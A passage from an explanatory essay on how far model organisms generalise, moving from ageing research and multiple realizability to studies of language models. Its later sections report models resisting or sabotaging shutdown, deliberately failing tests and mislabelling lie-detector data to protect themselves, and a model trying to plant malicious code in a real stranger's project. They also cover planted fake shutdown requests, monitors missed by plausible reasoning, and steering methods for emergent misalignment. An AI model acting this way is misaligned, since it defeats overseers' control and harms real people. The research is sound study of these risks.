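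Other experiments cast doubt on several parts of this argument. In 2005, two groups found that resveratrol activated SIRT1 only when the test molecule carried an artificial fluorescent tag, and one of the groups saw no effect on yeast lifespan. In 2011, researchers compared the long-lived worms and flies with controls that had the same genetic background, and most or all of the difference in lifespan disappeared. Resveratrol helped mice on a very fatty diet live longer, but in the Interventions Testing Program it had no effect on the lifespan of mice on a normal diet. GlaxoSmithKline closed Sirtris's offices in 2013.

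Sinclair's group later showed that resveratrol can activate SIRT1 on some natural targets, so the tag doesn't explain all of the activation. Sirtuins also have real effects on metabolism, but there is no good reason to expect resveratrol to lengthen human life. The genes were conserved. The main problem was that their effects on lifespan in worms and flies were smaller than they had looked, so there was little effect for mammals to share through common descent.

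### Two monkey studies that disagreed

Researchers have tested calorie restriction in primates for longer than they have tested rapamycin. In the late 1980s, the University of Wisconsin and the US National Institute on Aging (NIA) each began a study of rhesus monkeys, which usually live about 26 years in captivity. Monkeys on restricted diets survived longer than controls in the Wisconsin study but not in the NIA study.

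The two teams later combined their records to find out why, in *Caloric restriction improves health and survival of rhesus monkeys* (Mattison, Colman and colleagues, 2017). Among the 76 Wisconsin monkeys, those on the normal diet died at almost twice the rate of those on restricted diets, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.1. The 121 NIA monkeys showed no significant difference, and the studies had differed in several ways:

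- **Food for the control group.** Wisconsin's control monkeys could eat nearly as much as they wanted during the day. The NIA gave its controls measured portions, and most of them weighed less than Wisconsin's. They may already have had much of the benefit of eating less.
- **Diet.** Sugar made up 45% of the carbohydrate in Wisconsin's food and less than 7% in the NIA's. Wisconsin's food also had about twice as much fat.
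- **Age.** Wisconsin restricted only adults. The NIA started some monkeys as young as one year old, and the early starters on restricted diets showed signs of dying sooner than their controls.
- **Disease.** Endometriosis, a disorder of the tissue that lines the womb, killed 12 of the 44 NIA females that started young, and only 2 of Wisconsin's 30 females.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers worked them out after seeing the results. The best support for the first explanation comes from the NIA males that were already old when they entered the study. Both the restricted and the control animals ate about as little as Wisconsin's restricted monkeys, and both groups lived unusually long.

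The studies agreed more closely on health. Control monkeys developed age-related conditions at 2.7 times the rate of monkeys on restricted diets in Wisconsin and 2.1 times the rate at the NIA, excluding monkeys that were already old when they entered the study. Cancer was also less common on restricted diets at both sites.

Mattison and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms of calorie restriction probably apply to people too, but the evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker than the evidence for a shared benefit. In *Will calorie restriction work in humans?*, Cava and Fontana (2013) point out that many of the hormonal and metabolic changes typical of long-lived restricted rodents did not occur in either group of monkeys. Some of the benefit in Wisconsin may simply have come from eating less of a sugary diet.

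### Human genes that affect the same pathways

Nobody can run a lifespan experiment on people, but some people inherit changes in these pathways. In 2008, Bradley Willcox and colleagues compared 213 Japanese American men in Hawaii who lived to at least 95 with 402 who died before 81. Men with two copies of one variant of *FOXO3*, a human version of *daf-16*, had 2.75 times the odds of being in the long-lived group. Several studies in other populations have found a similar link, but the effect in the whole population is probably smaller than in this first study. Genome-wide searches have found much stronger evidence for *APOE*, a gene that affects cholesterol and the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

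The rare condition Laron syndrome has a much larger effect on the pathway. Growth hormone normally prompts the body to make IGF-1, but people with Laron syndrome have faulty growth hormone receptors, so they make very little IGF-1 and are very short. Mice without the receptor live much longer than normal mice, so these patients are the nearest human equivalent of a long-lived mutant.

Researchers followed a group of patients with the condition in Ecuador for 22 years. *The Exon 3-Deleted Growth Hormone Receptor (d3GHR) Polymorphism* reports that none had diabetes and only one had cancer, which was not fatal. Among people without the condition, 5% had diabetes and 17% had cancer. A wider survey, cited in *From Churchill to Elephants*, found that none of 222 patients with inherited IGF-1 deficiency had a history of cancer, compared with 9–24% of their relatives.

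The Ecuadorian patients did not live significantly longer, though (*Impact of Growth Hormone-Related Mutations on Mammalian Aging*). They died from accidents, alcohol and seizures more often than their relatives did, which could hide slower ageing. Werner and Laron (2023), in *Insulin-like growth factors and aging*, caution that a single mutation's effect on human lifespan is very difficult to assess. The mutations seem to protect people as well as mice against cancer and diabetes, but they may not lengthen human life.

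### Rapamycin trials in dogs and people

Pet dogs age several times faster than people and live in the same homes, so they are a useful step between laboratory mice and patients. The Test of Rapamycin in Aging Dogs (TRIAD) gives healthy, middle-aged large dogs either rapamycin or placebo once a week. It screened 252 dogs and enrolled 158, and it measures heart function and cognition as well as survival (Nagy, 2026, *Why canine healthspan matters more than lifespan*). The trial should run for three years, and in May 2026 Lamming reported that it had no results yet. With so few dogs, it will probably detect only a large effect on lifespan.

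In preliminary results from a study of 66 marmosets, which are small monkeys, those given rapamycin lived about 15% longer. If the full study confirms this, rapamycin can lengthen life in a primate as well as in mice, but it was unpublished as of May 2026.

Human trials have been too short to measure lifespan. The longest so far, PEARL, gave 114 people aged 50 to 85 either placebo or one of two weekly doses of rapamycin for 48 weeks. Moel, Harinath and colleagues (2025) report in *Influence of rapamycin on safety and healthspan metrics after one year* that the main outcome, fat around the internal organs, did not change. Women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain, but a trial with many secondary outcomes will often produce one or two such results by chance. The capsules delivered only about a third of the intended dose.

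Other trials had mixed results. Six weeks of everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin, improved older people's response to a flu vaccine. In a later trial, a different TOR blocker reduced laboratory-confirmed respiratory infections but not the number of people who felt ill. In a trial with 40 inactive adults who began exercising, those on rapamycin improved less on a test of standing up from a chair. When ten people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment took 1 mg of rapamycin a day, researchers found none in their spinal fluid. As with several psychiatric drugs, a failure at that dose would be weak evidence about the mechanism in the brain.

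*What is the clinical evidence to support off-label rapamycin therapy in healthy adults?* (Hands, Lustgarten and colleagues, 2025), a review, found that human data had not established that rapamycin delays ageing. Larger trials are coming, including one that will follow 726 people aged 60 to 65 for at least a year and measure "intrinsic capacity", a combination of physical and mental abilities. That trial could show that people function better on the drug, but not that they live longer.

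Researchers would like an early sign that a treatment will lengthen life. *Scientists find ways to extend mice's lives* (Afshar, 2026) describes a study of male mice on five treatments known to lengthen life, including rapamycin and calorie restriction. After eight months, before any difference in survival had appeared, small molecules in the mice's tissues distinguished treated animals from untreated ones. Such a pattern might one day shorten human trials. But it could show only that the treatment was taken, so researchers would first have to show that people who develop the pattern live longer.

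### What common descent leaves open

Conservation gives good reason to believe that people have these pathways and that the pathways respond to food, hormones and drugs much as they do in mice. But it is a poor predictor of the size of the benefit. Reducing TOR activity can more than double a worm's lifespan, while the best result in the three-dose mouse experiment was a 26% increase, and nobody has measured the effect in people. The effect may be smaller in mice because worms can draw on the defences of the dauer stage, which mammals don't have.

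Many of the side effects are conserved too, but mouse experiments understate their harm. Long-term high doses of rapamycin also suppress TOR's second complex, which raises blood sugar and weakens the immune system in both mice and people. Laboratory mice live in clean cages and rarely develop clogged arteries, so they can tolerate changes that might kill a person. Knowing the mechanism helps, because weekly doses mostly spare the second complex. But weekly doses also block the first complex less, and higher doses have generally worked better in mice.

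Lifespan depends on what animals die of, a late stage of the mechanism at which mice and people differ. Cancer kills a large share of laboratory mice, and researchers who studied male mice extensively concluded that rapamycin mainly delayed cancer and did not slow ageing in general. Others have found improvements in the heart, liver and tendons of treated mice, so it is still unclear whether rapamycin slows ageing more broadly. If it mainly delays cancer, comparative process tracing would lead us to expect a smaller gain for people, who die of heart disease more often than mice do, even if rapamycin acts on TOR in the same way in both.

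## When the same behaviour has different causes inside

Common descent makes it more likely that two species do the same thing by the same mechanism. But evolution can change a mechanism and keep its result, and systems with no common ancestor may never have shared a mechanism. Philosophers call the idea that different mechanisms can produce the same function or behaviour multiple realizability. The two compulsively grooming mice are a small example, since one has faulty synapses and the other faulty immune cells.

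### Pain, money and jade

Hilary Putnam made the idea famous in a 1967 paper arguing against the theory that each mental state is a particular brain state. If pain were one physical and chemical state, every animal that feels pain would need a brain capable of that state. Putnam was sure that octopuses feel pain, and their brains are built very differently from ours. He proposed instead that a state is pain because of its function, roughly what causes it and what it leads the animal to do.

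Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences in 1974, in *Special Sciences*. Gresham's law in economics holds that bad money drives out good. It applies whether people pay with coins, shells or cheques, but no physical description fits all of those payments and nothing else. Fodor concluded that economics and psychology can have laws of their own, whatever the things they study are made of.

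Jaegwon Kim accepted much of this in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) but drew a less comfortable conclusion. His example was jade, the name of two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a geologist measures a thousand pieces of jade, all of which happen to be jadeite, and finds that each has a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre. The geologist has learned nothing about nephrite, whose density is nearer 3.0, and wouldn't learn anything about it by measuring more jadeite.

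Kim argued that we can generalise from one member of a kind to another because they share causal powers, which come from the mechanism that realises the kind. If unrelated mechanisms produce pain in people and octopuses, "pain" is like "jade", a single name for two different minerals. We could have separate sciences of human and octopus pain, but evidence about one would not support conclusions about the other. Fodor replied in 1997 that psychology and economics find generalisations that hold across different mechanisms, though he admitted that he couldn't explain why.

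Kim's argument is a serious problem for research on misaligned model organisms. If researchers train a hundred language models to deceive people, using similar examples each time, the models may all deceive by the same mechanism, just as a hundred samples of jade may all be jadeite. A detector that works on all of them could still fail on a model that deceives by a different mechanism.

### Which differences count

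Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro think that multiple realization is much rarer than Putnam and Fodor supposed. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), they argue that two systems count as a case only if they do the same thing in relevantly different ways, and that many internal differences don't affect how they do it. Shapiro had earlier illustrated this with corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull corks by the same mechanism. A corkscrew with two hinged arms and one with a single lever are better candidates for multiple realization, because they apply force differently.

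This reply reduces the number of cases to which Kim's argument applies, but researchers still have to work out which differences are relevant, and that depends on what they want to predict. For example, the metal a corkscrew is made of matters for predicting whether it will corrode in salt water, but not for predicting how it pulls a cork.

A biological example comes from the stomach of crabs and lobsters, where a small group of neurons fires in a fixed, repeating order to drive the muscles that filter food. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated this rhythm in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), using a model with three cells and seven synapses. They ran every combination of five or six versions of each cell and five or six strengths for each synapse, a total of 20,250,000 circuits.

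About 4 million of the circuits (20%) produced a rhythm of the right general type. About 450,000 (2.2%) also stayed within the range of recordings from real lobsters on every feature the researchers measured. Some of these had nearly identical rhythms even though their synapses and cell properties differed greatly. (The simulated symptom networks of depression were the reverse case, because changing only the strength of the connections changed the outcome.)

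A simulation can show only that such variety is possible. Marder's laboratory later measured the same identifiable neurons in different crabs and found that some electrical currents varied two- to fourfold in strength between healthy animals. When researchers warmed the crabs' neurons well beyond their usual temperature range, rhythms that had looked alike broke down in different ways.

Polger and Shapiro could reasonably call this one mechanism with different settings, since every circuit has the same cells and connections. That description is good enough to predict a crab's rhythm at ordinary temperatures, but not to predict the effect of heat or of a drug that blocks one of the currents. Two systems that behave identically in normal conditions may respond differently to an intervention, and researchers usually study a model because they hope to intervene.

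### Two ways to add on a clock

Neural networks can also learn different methods for the same task. The clearest example comes from tiny networks that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that one such network represented numbers as points on circles and added them by combining their angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 is at 30° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 120°, the position of 4.

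Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described a second method in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Some networks averaged the positions of the two numbers. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8, at the other end of the same diameter. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and each diameter corresponds to one answer. The method fails if the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every diameter. The networks avoided this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

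Both kinds of network gave the right answers, so accuracy tests could not have told them apart. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them because a network that averages has a weaker signal when the two numbers are far apart on a circle. They also found that small changes in a network's design or starting values could switch it from one method to the other, even when the training data stayed the same.

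The finding left open how different the two methods are. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that these networks all carry out a single, more abstract algorithm, a version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from partial information about it. This is essentially Polger and Shapiro's reply applied to neural networks. Both descriptions can be right, but predicting which sums a damaged network would get wrong requires the more detailed one.

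### Why a model might resist shutdown

Some language models keep working after an instruction to stop, or interfere with the mechanism that would stop them. Safety researchers worry about this because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it stays switched on. But several causes could produce the same resistance, and for each one we would expect a different change to reduce it.

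| Possible cause | Change that should reduce resistance |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation: the model acts to avoid its own deletion or replacement | Making shutdown less costly to the model |
| Pursuit of the task: stopping would leave work unfinished | Letting the model finish first, or giving the work to someone else |
| Ambiguous instructions: the model has orders both to finish and to stop | Stating which order takes priority |
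| Role-play: the model acts out a familiar story about machines | Removing whatever makes the situation resemble the story |

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and, partway through, told them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some of the models sabotaged the shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a follow-up on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, with 1,000 runs of each version of the experiment. Any response except immediately asking for the next problem counted as resistance.

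With the original instructions, the model complied with the shutdown order 7% of the time. When the researchers warned it that it might have to shut down and must allow this, compliance rose to 84%. When they made clear that this order took priority over all others, compliance reached 100%. It stayed at 100% when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, which should have triggered any strong tendency towards self-preservation. The model also complied every time when the shutdown order came after it had finished the problems.

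These results are good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in that model and setting. They distinguish less clearly between ambiguous instructions and pursuit of the task, because telling a model that shutdown takes priority also tells it that the maths no longer matters. *Why did my model do that*, a guide to investigating models' motives, calls changing the prompt the most effective way to test an explanation, but warns that it can be hard to know what else the change has altered.

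A reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that explicit instructions might outweigh a model's reasons for avoiding shutdown without removing them, just as an employee who works through lunch on the boss's orders may still be hungry. On this view, it is worrying that the model worked out that staying on would help it finish the task, because the same reasoning could lead to other harmful actions that nobody thought to forbid. That is a fair concern about the future, but a model that reasons this way is still pursuing its task.

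Clearer instructions also didn't work equally well on every model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews Palisade's later tests of thirteen models. A request to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% in its o3, but xAI's Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its resistance to 2%.

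Tests of newer models suggest that several of these causes are real. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on simulated workplace decisions, using pairs of scenarios that differed only in who would bear the consequences. In one pair, models labelled examples for training a lie detector. They mislabelled deceptive examples 21% of the time when the detector would monitor the model itself, and 7% when it would monitor another AI system or a human employee. In another pair, models deliberately failed a short test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when it would not. The task and the clarity of the instructions stayed the same within each pair, so the difference looks like self-preservation, at least in the models' behaviour.

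Other pairs suggested the opposite. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Models obstructed a budget cut at least as often when it threatened an ordinary software tool (64%) as when it threatened the models themselves (51%).

A model may also keep working because it reasonably doubts that an order to stop is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of programming work and gave models a way to check that each request came from an authorised operator. On one set of tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 carried on in 23% of cases in an earlier version without this check, and in none with it. But doubt can't fully explain every model's behaviour. In recorded sessions with real developers, 61% of the cases of non-compliance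 came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because its work was finished but not yet submitted.

Role-play is the hardest cause to rule out. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, judged that role-play could still explain the results of two prominent studies of self-preservation, because both relied on artificial crises and gave the models explicit goals. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a cleverer design, in which models judged the same upgrade twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as its proposed successor. A model that recommended keeping the old system when it was that system, but replacing it when it was the successor, was probably favouring itself. But a model that was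 good at playing its assigned role would do the same.

Telling a model that it is in a test doesn't solve this problem. When Zhang and colleagues did this, self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%. This suggests that the models weren't resisting because they mistook the test for reality, but they could still have been playing a role while knowing that the scenario wasn't real.

### The UK AI Security Institute's investigation

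In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and some of its usual safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs its actions went outside the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

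The model's written reasoning described the stranger as a simulated character in the exercise. The most innocent explanation was therefore that the model believed this, in which case it should have stopped once it learned the person was real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the software's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the internet was real. For each number of statements they tried, they let the model continue from the summary 25 times in a simulated environment.

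The model continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 statements in place. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it needed only about four statements to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person.

This is strong evidence that the model didn't simply lack information. It could use the statements to answer a question, but they didn't change what it did. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were also poor. In one, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Ordinary carelessness should have produced some errors in the other direction.

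They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusions let it finish its tasks. Motivated reasoning would then be a form of task pursuit. They had no access to details of the training, so their evidence is indirect. Another possible explanation, compatible with the first, is that safety training taught the model to answer questions about harm correctly but carried over badly to long and difficult tasks.

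Unclear instructions also remain part of the explanation. Cyber Daily reports that the exercise had no apparent solution because of a configuration error, and that the testers hadn't thought they needed to forbid manipulating people. When Järviniemi and colleagues added an explicit order not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The order prevented most of the attacks, which sixteen statements of fact had failed to do. With only 25 runs, the true rate under the prohibition could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%, which is still far too high for an action of this kind.

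The model may also have doubted the added statements and suspected, correctly, that the replays were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues think this possibility doesn't undermine their main findings about Mythos 5. In a separate set of 100 simulated exercises, the model more often treated the online services as real than as simulated in its reasoning, and it still tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Nothing in the exercise threatened the model, so self-preservation isn't needed to explain its behaviour.

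Good behaviour can also have more than one cause. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never continued the attack in the replays. But newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of the simulated exercises. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising tests.

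### Choosing a remedy

The cause matters because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. Zhang and colleagues changed one feature of their scenarios at a time and recorded the reasons that models gave for resisting. When the models faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which they resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, but the share in which they resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the model, resistance for the sake of the task, as the models explained it, roughly halved, and resistance over their own fate didn't change. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but it is encouraging that each kind of resistance responded to the change one would expect.

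A developer worried about self-preservation could restrict or pause a model instead of deleting it, and shouldn't rely on the model's assessment of its own performance. If the task causes the behaviour instead, providing a backup and stating clearly that unfinished work is acceptable would help more.

The wrong remedy can also create a new problem. If a model ignores shutdown requests because they look fake, training it to obey all of them could make it easy to sabotage. Biyani and colleagues planted false shutdown requests in files that models read while working, and gave the models no way to verify them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, stopped for 26 of the 32 false ones. Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none of them, but it often ignored genuine requests too. Giving a model a way to verify requests addresses the original cause without making the model easy to sabotage.

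If the behaviour comes from role-play, the remedy would be to change what the model learns from. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers have blamed an earlier model's blackmail attempts on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If they are right, changing the training text might help more than adding another rule to the prompt.

Motivated reasoning is harder to fix because giving the model better information doesn't reliably change what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues' hypothesis implies that developers would have to stop rewarding convenient conclusions during training. They also note that in a similar incident at Anthropic, a monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate. A monitor would therefore need to check what the model does against what it was allowed to do, without relying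 on the model's explanation.

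## Shared internal representations in language models trained to be misaligned

Language models can resist shutdown for several different reasons, but we can't infer from this how often models that misbehave in similar ways share internal mechanisms. Researchers can investigate this by training several models on different harmful examples and comparing their activations. They have mostly done so with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

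### From insecure code to harmful advice

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then praised dictators, recommended crimes and argued for enslaving humans in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions Betley's team had selected, but 6% on a set of 48.

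*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. The teaching version contained the same kind of flawed code, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about whoever wrote them. The contrast is less clear in smaller models, though. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter model on each version, the teaching version produced slightly more misaligned answers.

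Outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o's activations, so Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues made smaller, openly available models misaligned. Instead of the code, they trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to do dangerous sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time. Coherence matters because a damaged model can produce alarming sentences by accident. A second language model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence.

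Turner and colleagues also found the effect in models with only 0.5 billion parameters. In some experiments, they kept the model's original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter. This adapter could only add multiples of a single vector to the activations at one layer, which made the change easier to study.

### Adding and removing a direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues then tested whether models trained on different data had become misaligned in the same way. The test went roughly as follows, where h stands for the activations at one layer.

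1. Collect answers from a misaligned model and sort them into misaligned and aligned ones.
2. Average the activations over each group of answers.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction: v = mean(h for misaligned answers) − mean(h for aligned answers).
4. Add the direction to a normal model as it runs: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength.
5. Remove the direction from a misaligned model: h′ = h − (h·u)u, where u is v scaled to a length of 1. The product h·u is the amount of the direction present in the activations, so this step sets that amount to zero and leaves everything else alone.
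6. Remove the same direction from models that learned from other data.

Adding the direction made a normal model misaligned. Nadaf reports that when Soligo and colleagues took a direction from layer 24 and removed it at every layer of one model, the model's rate of misaligned answers fell from 17% to 0.25%. Removing it only at layer 24 reduced the rate to 4%. Removing the same direction also reduced misalignment by 90% and 78% in models trained on other data with other adapters.

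A probe cannot show that a direction contributes to harmful answers. If misaligned answers tend to be blunter than aligned ones, a probe might distinguish them perfectly by detecting bluntness. Removing the direction it relied on would then make the answers politer but no less harmful, so that direction would be only a marker. If removing a direction does make the answers less harmful, the harm depends at least partly on that direction, which makes it a mediator.

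Adding a direction to a normal model's activations gives weaker evidence about how fine-tuning causes misalignment than removing it from those of the fine-tuned model. There may be many ways to make a normal model behave badly, and adding the direction needn't work the same way as fine-tuning. Removal can mislead too, because deleting part of the activations may damage the model. Researchers therefore check that the answers stay coherent and that removing a random direction doesn't reduce bad behaviour as much.

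### Persona features

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, searched for the cause without choosing a direction in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction and only a few active at once. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and all the copies became broadly misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

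Wang and colleagues picked 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had become more active after fine-tuning, and steered GPT-4o with each one. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", is active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies reduced their misalignment. The change in its activity also distinguished every misaligned copy from every aligned one. Its activity rose when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, which was too little to produce any misaligned answers in their tests.

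Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character, so training on bad advice strengthens that character and makes its other behaviors more likely too.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a grader scores them. When they rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, for wrong answers, it became misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona" or being "AntiGPT". In ordinary fine-tuning, another model writes the bad answers, and the model being trained might pick up misalignment from the details of that text. A score contains far less information, so they suggest that training may draw on a representation the model already has. The ten features come from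 GPT-4o, though, so for o3-mini the evidence of a persona is mainly what the model wrote.

A model trained on bad medical advice can also become harmful on other subjects. In 2026 Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued that this general solution is more stable and efficient than the narrow one, which makes it easier for training to reach. This seems plausible, since a model that is harmful only about medicine has to learn both the harmful behaviour and when to hold it back.

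The misaligned models differed in ways that the name "toxic persona" doesn't describe. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while those trained on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. The insecure-code model differed most from the rest. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested 8 open models and 13 datasets and likewise found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently.

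### When the directions don't match

Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite:

cosine of a and b = (a·b) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the misalignment directions were (4, 3) for a medical model, (3, 4) for a financial model and (−3, 4) for a code model. Each has a length of 5. The dot product of the medical and financial directions is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The dot product of the medical and code directions is 4×(−3) + 3×4 = 0, so their cosine is 0. Removing the medical direction would shrink the financial direction from a length of 5 to 1.4 and leave the code direction unchanged.

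Real activations have thousands of numbers (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model), so two random directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine typically about 0.014 in size (1/√5,120). In all but four layers, Soligo and colleagues found cosines above 0.8 between directions from models trained on different data. These cosines are far above chance, but the directions aren't identical. Removing one of two directions with a cosine of 0.8 still leaves 60% of the other's length.

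Their datasets all consisted of people asking for advice and getting bad advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of training data on two base models, Olmo and Qwen. In one of their datasets, an assistant professes unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on this dataset also causes emergent misalignment. They also rewrote some datasets as code without changing the content.

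| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

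Changing only the format of the medical data reduced the cosine to 0.46, so part of the apparent misalignment direction seems to reflect how the training examples were laid out. On average, changing a dataset's format also roughly halved the misalignment it caused.

Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing the model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the rate to 15.28%. Removing a direction that played no role in the medical model should have had no effect, so this one presumably did play a role, perhaps by limiting misalignment. It would help to know how often removing a random direction from this model has a similar effect. Even so, the result is strong evidence against a single direction that researchers can remove from any misaligned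 model to make it safer.

They also object to the idea of a persona. Their misaligned models gave less harmful answers the further a question was from the training data in the base model's representations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that they had only instructed to be evil showed no consistent trend. This counts against a complete switch to an evil character, but a character that some questions bring out more than others could produce the same pattern.

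Another analysis found several weakly related directions within one base model, Llama-3.1-8B. In a 2025 draft on the forum LessWrong, Megasilverfist compared six misaligned versions of it from three research groups. The models' directions fell into three clusters: two medical models, a financial and a sports model, and two models trained on profanity and on malicious text. The angle between the medical cluster and the profanity and malicious-text cluster was 100° (a cosine of about −0.18).

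Steering with directions from the profanity and malicious models was 57–64% effective on the advice models, but steering with directions from the advice models was only 12–15% effective on the profanity and malicious models. If both groups shared one mechanism, we would expect transfer to be more even, but the groups also came from different laboratories with different training procedures. Adding a second kind of bad behaviour to an already misaligned model could also raise its score without any shared mechanism. Removing the directions would have been a better test of whether the models share a mechanism.

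*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports low similarity between misalignment features from different domains at every layer. Together, these results suggest that models trained on similar kinds of data do converge, but that the convergence is much narrower than it appeared in the first experiments.

### Changes in the weights

In the adapter experiments, the vector that a minimal adapter learned to add was puzzlingly dissimilar to the main misalignment direction, with a cosine similarity of only 0.04. As Nadaf notes, that is nearly three times the typical size of a chance cosine, but the two vectors are still nearly perpendicular.

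The adapter's effect on the activations nevertheless became more like the main direction in later layers, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.42 by layer 40. When Soligo and colleagues removed the small component along the main direction from what the adapter added, misalignment fell from 17% to 13%. They concluded that the adapter needs the main direction to cause misalignment downstream. Two models could therefore differ at an early stage of the mechanism and match at a later one, the situation Steel's comparative process tracing was designed for.

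Arturi and colleagues reported in 2025 that training models on different narrow tasks changed their weights along a small number of shared directions (overlapping parameter subspaces). This finding is separate from convergence in the activations, which the model computes using the weights that training changed.

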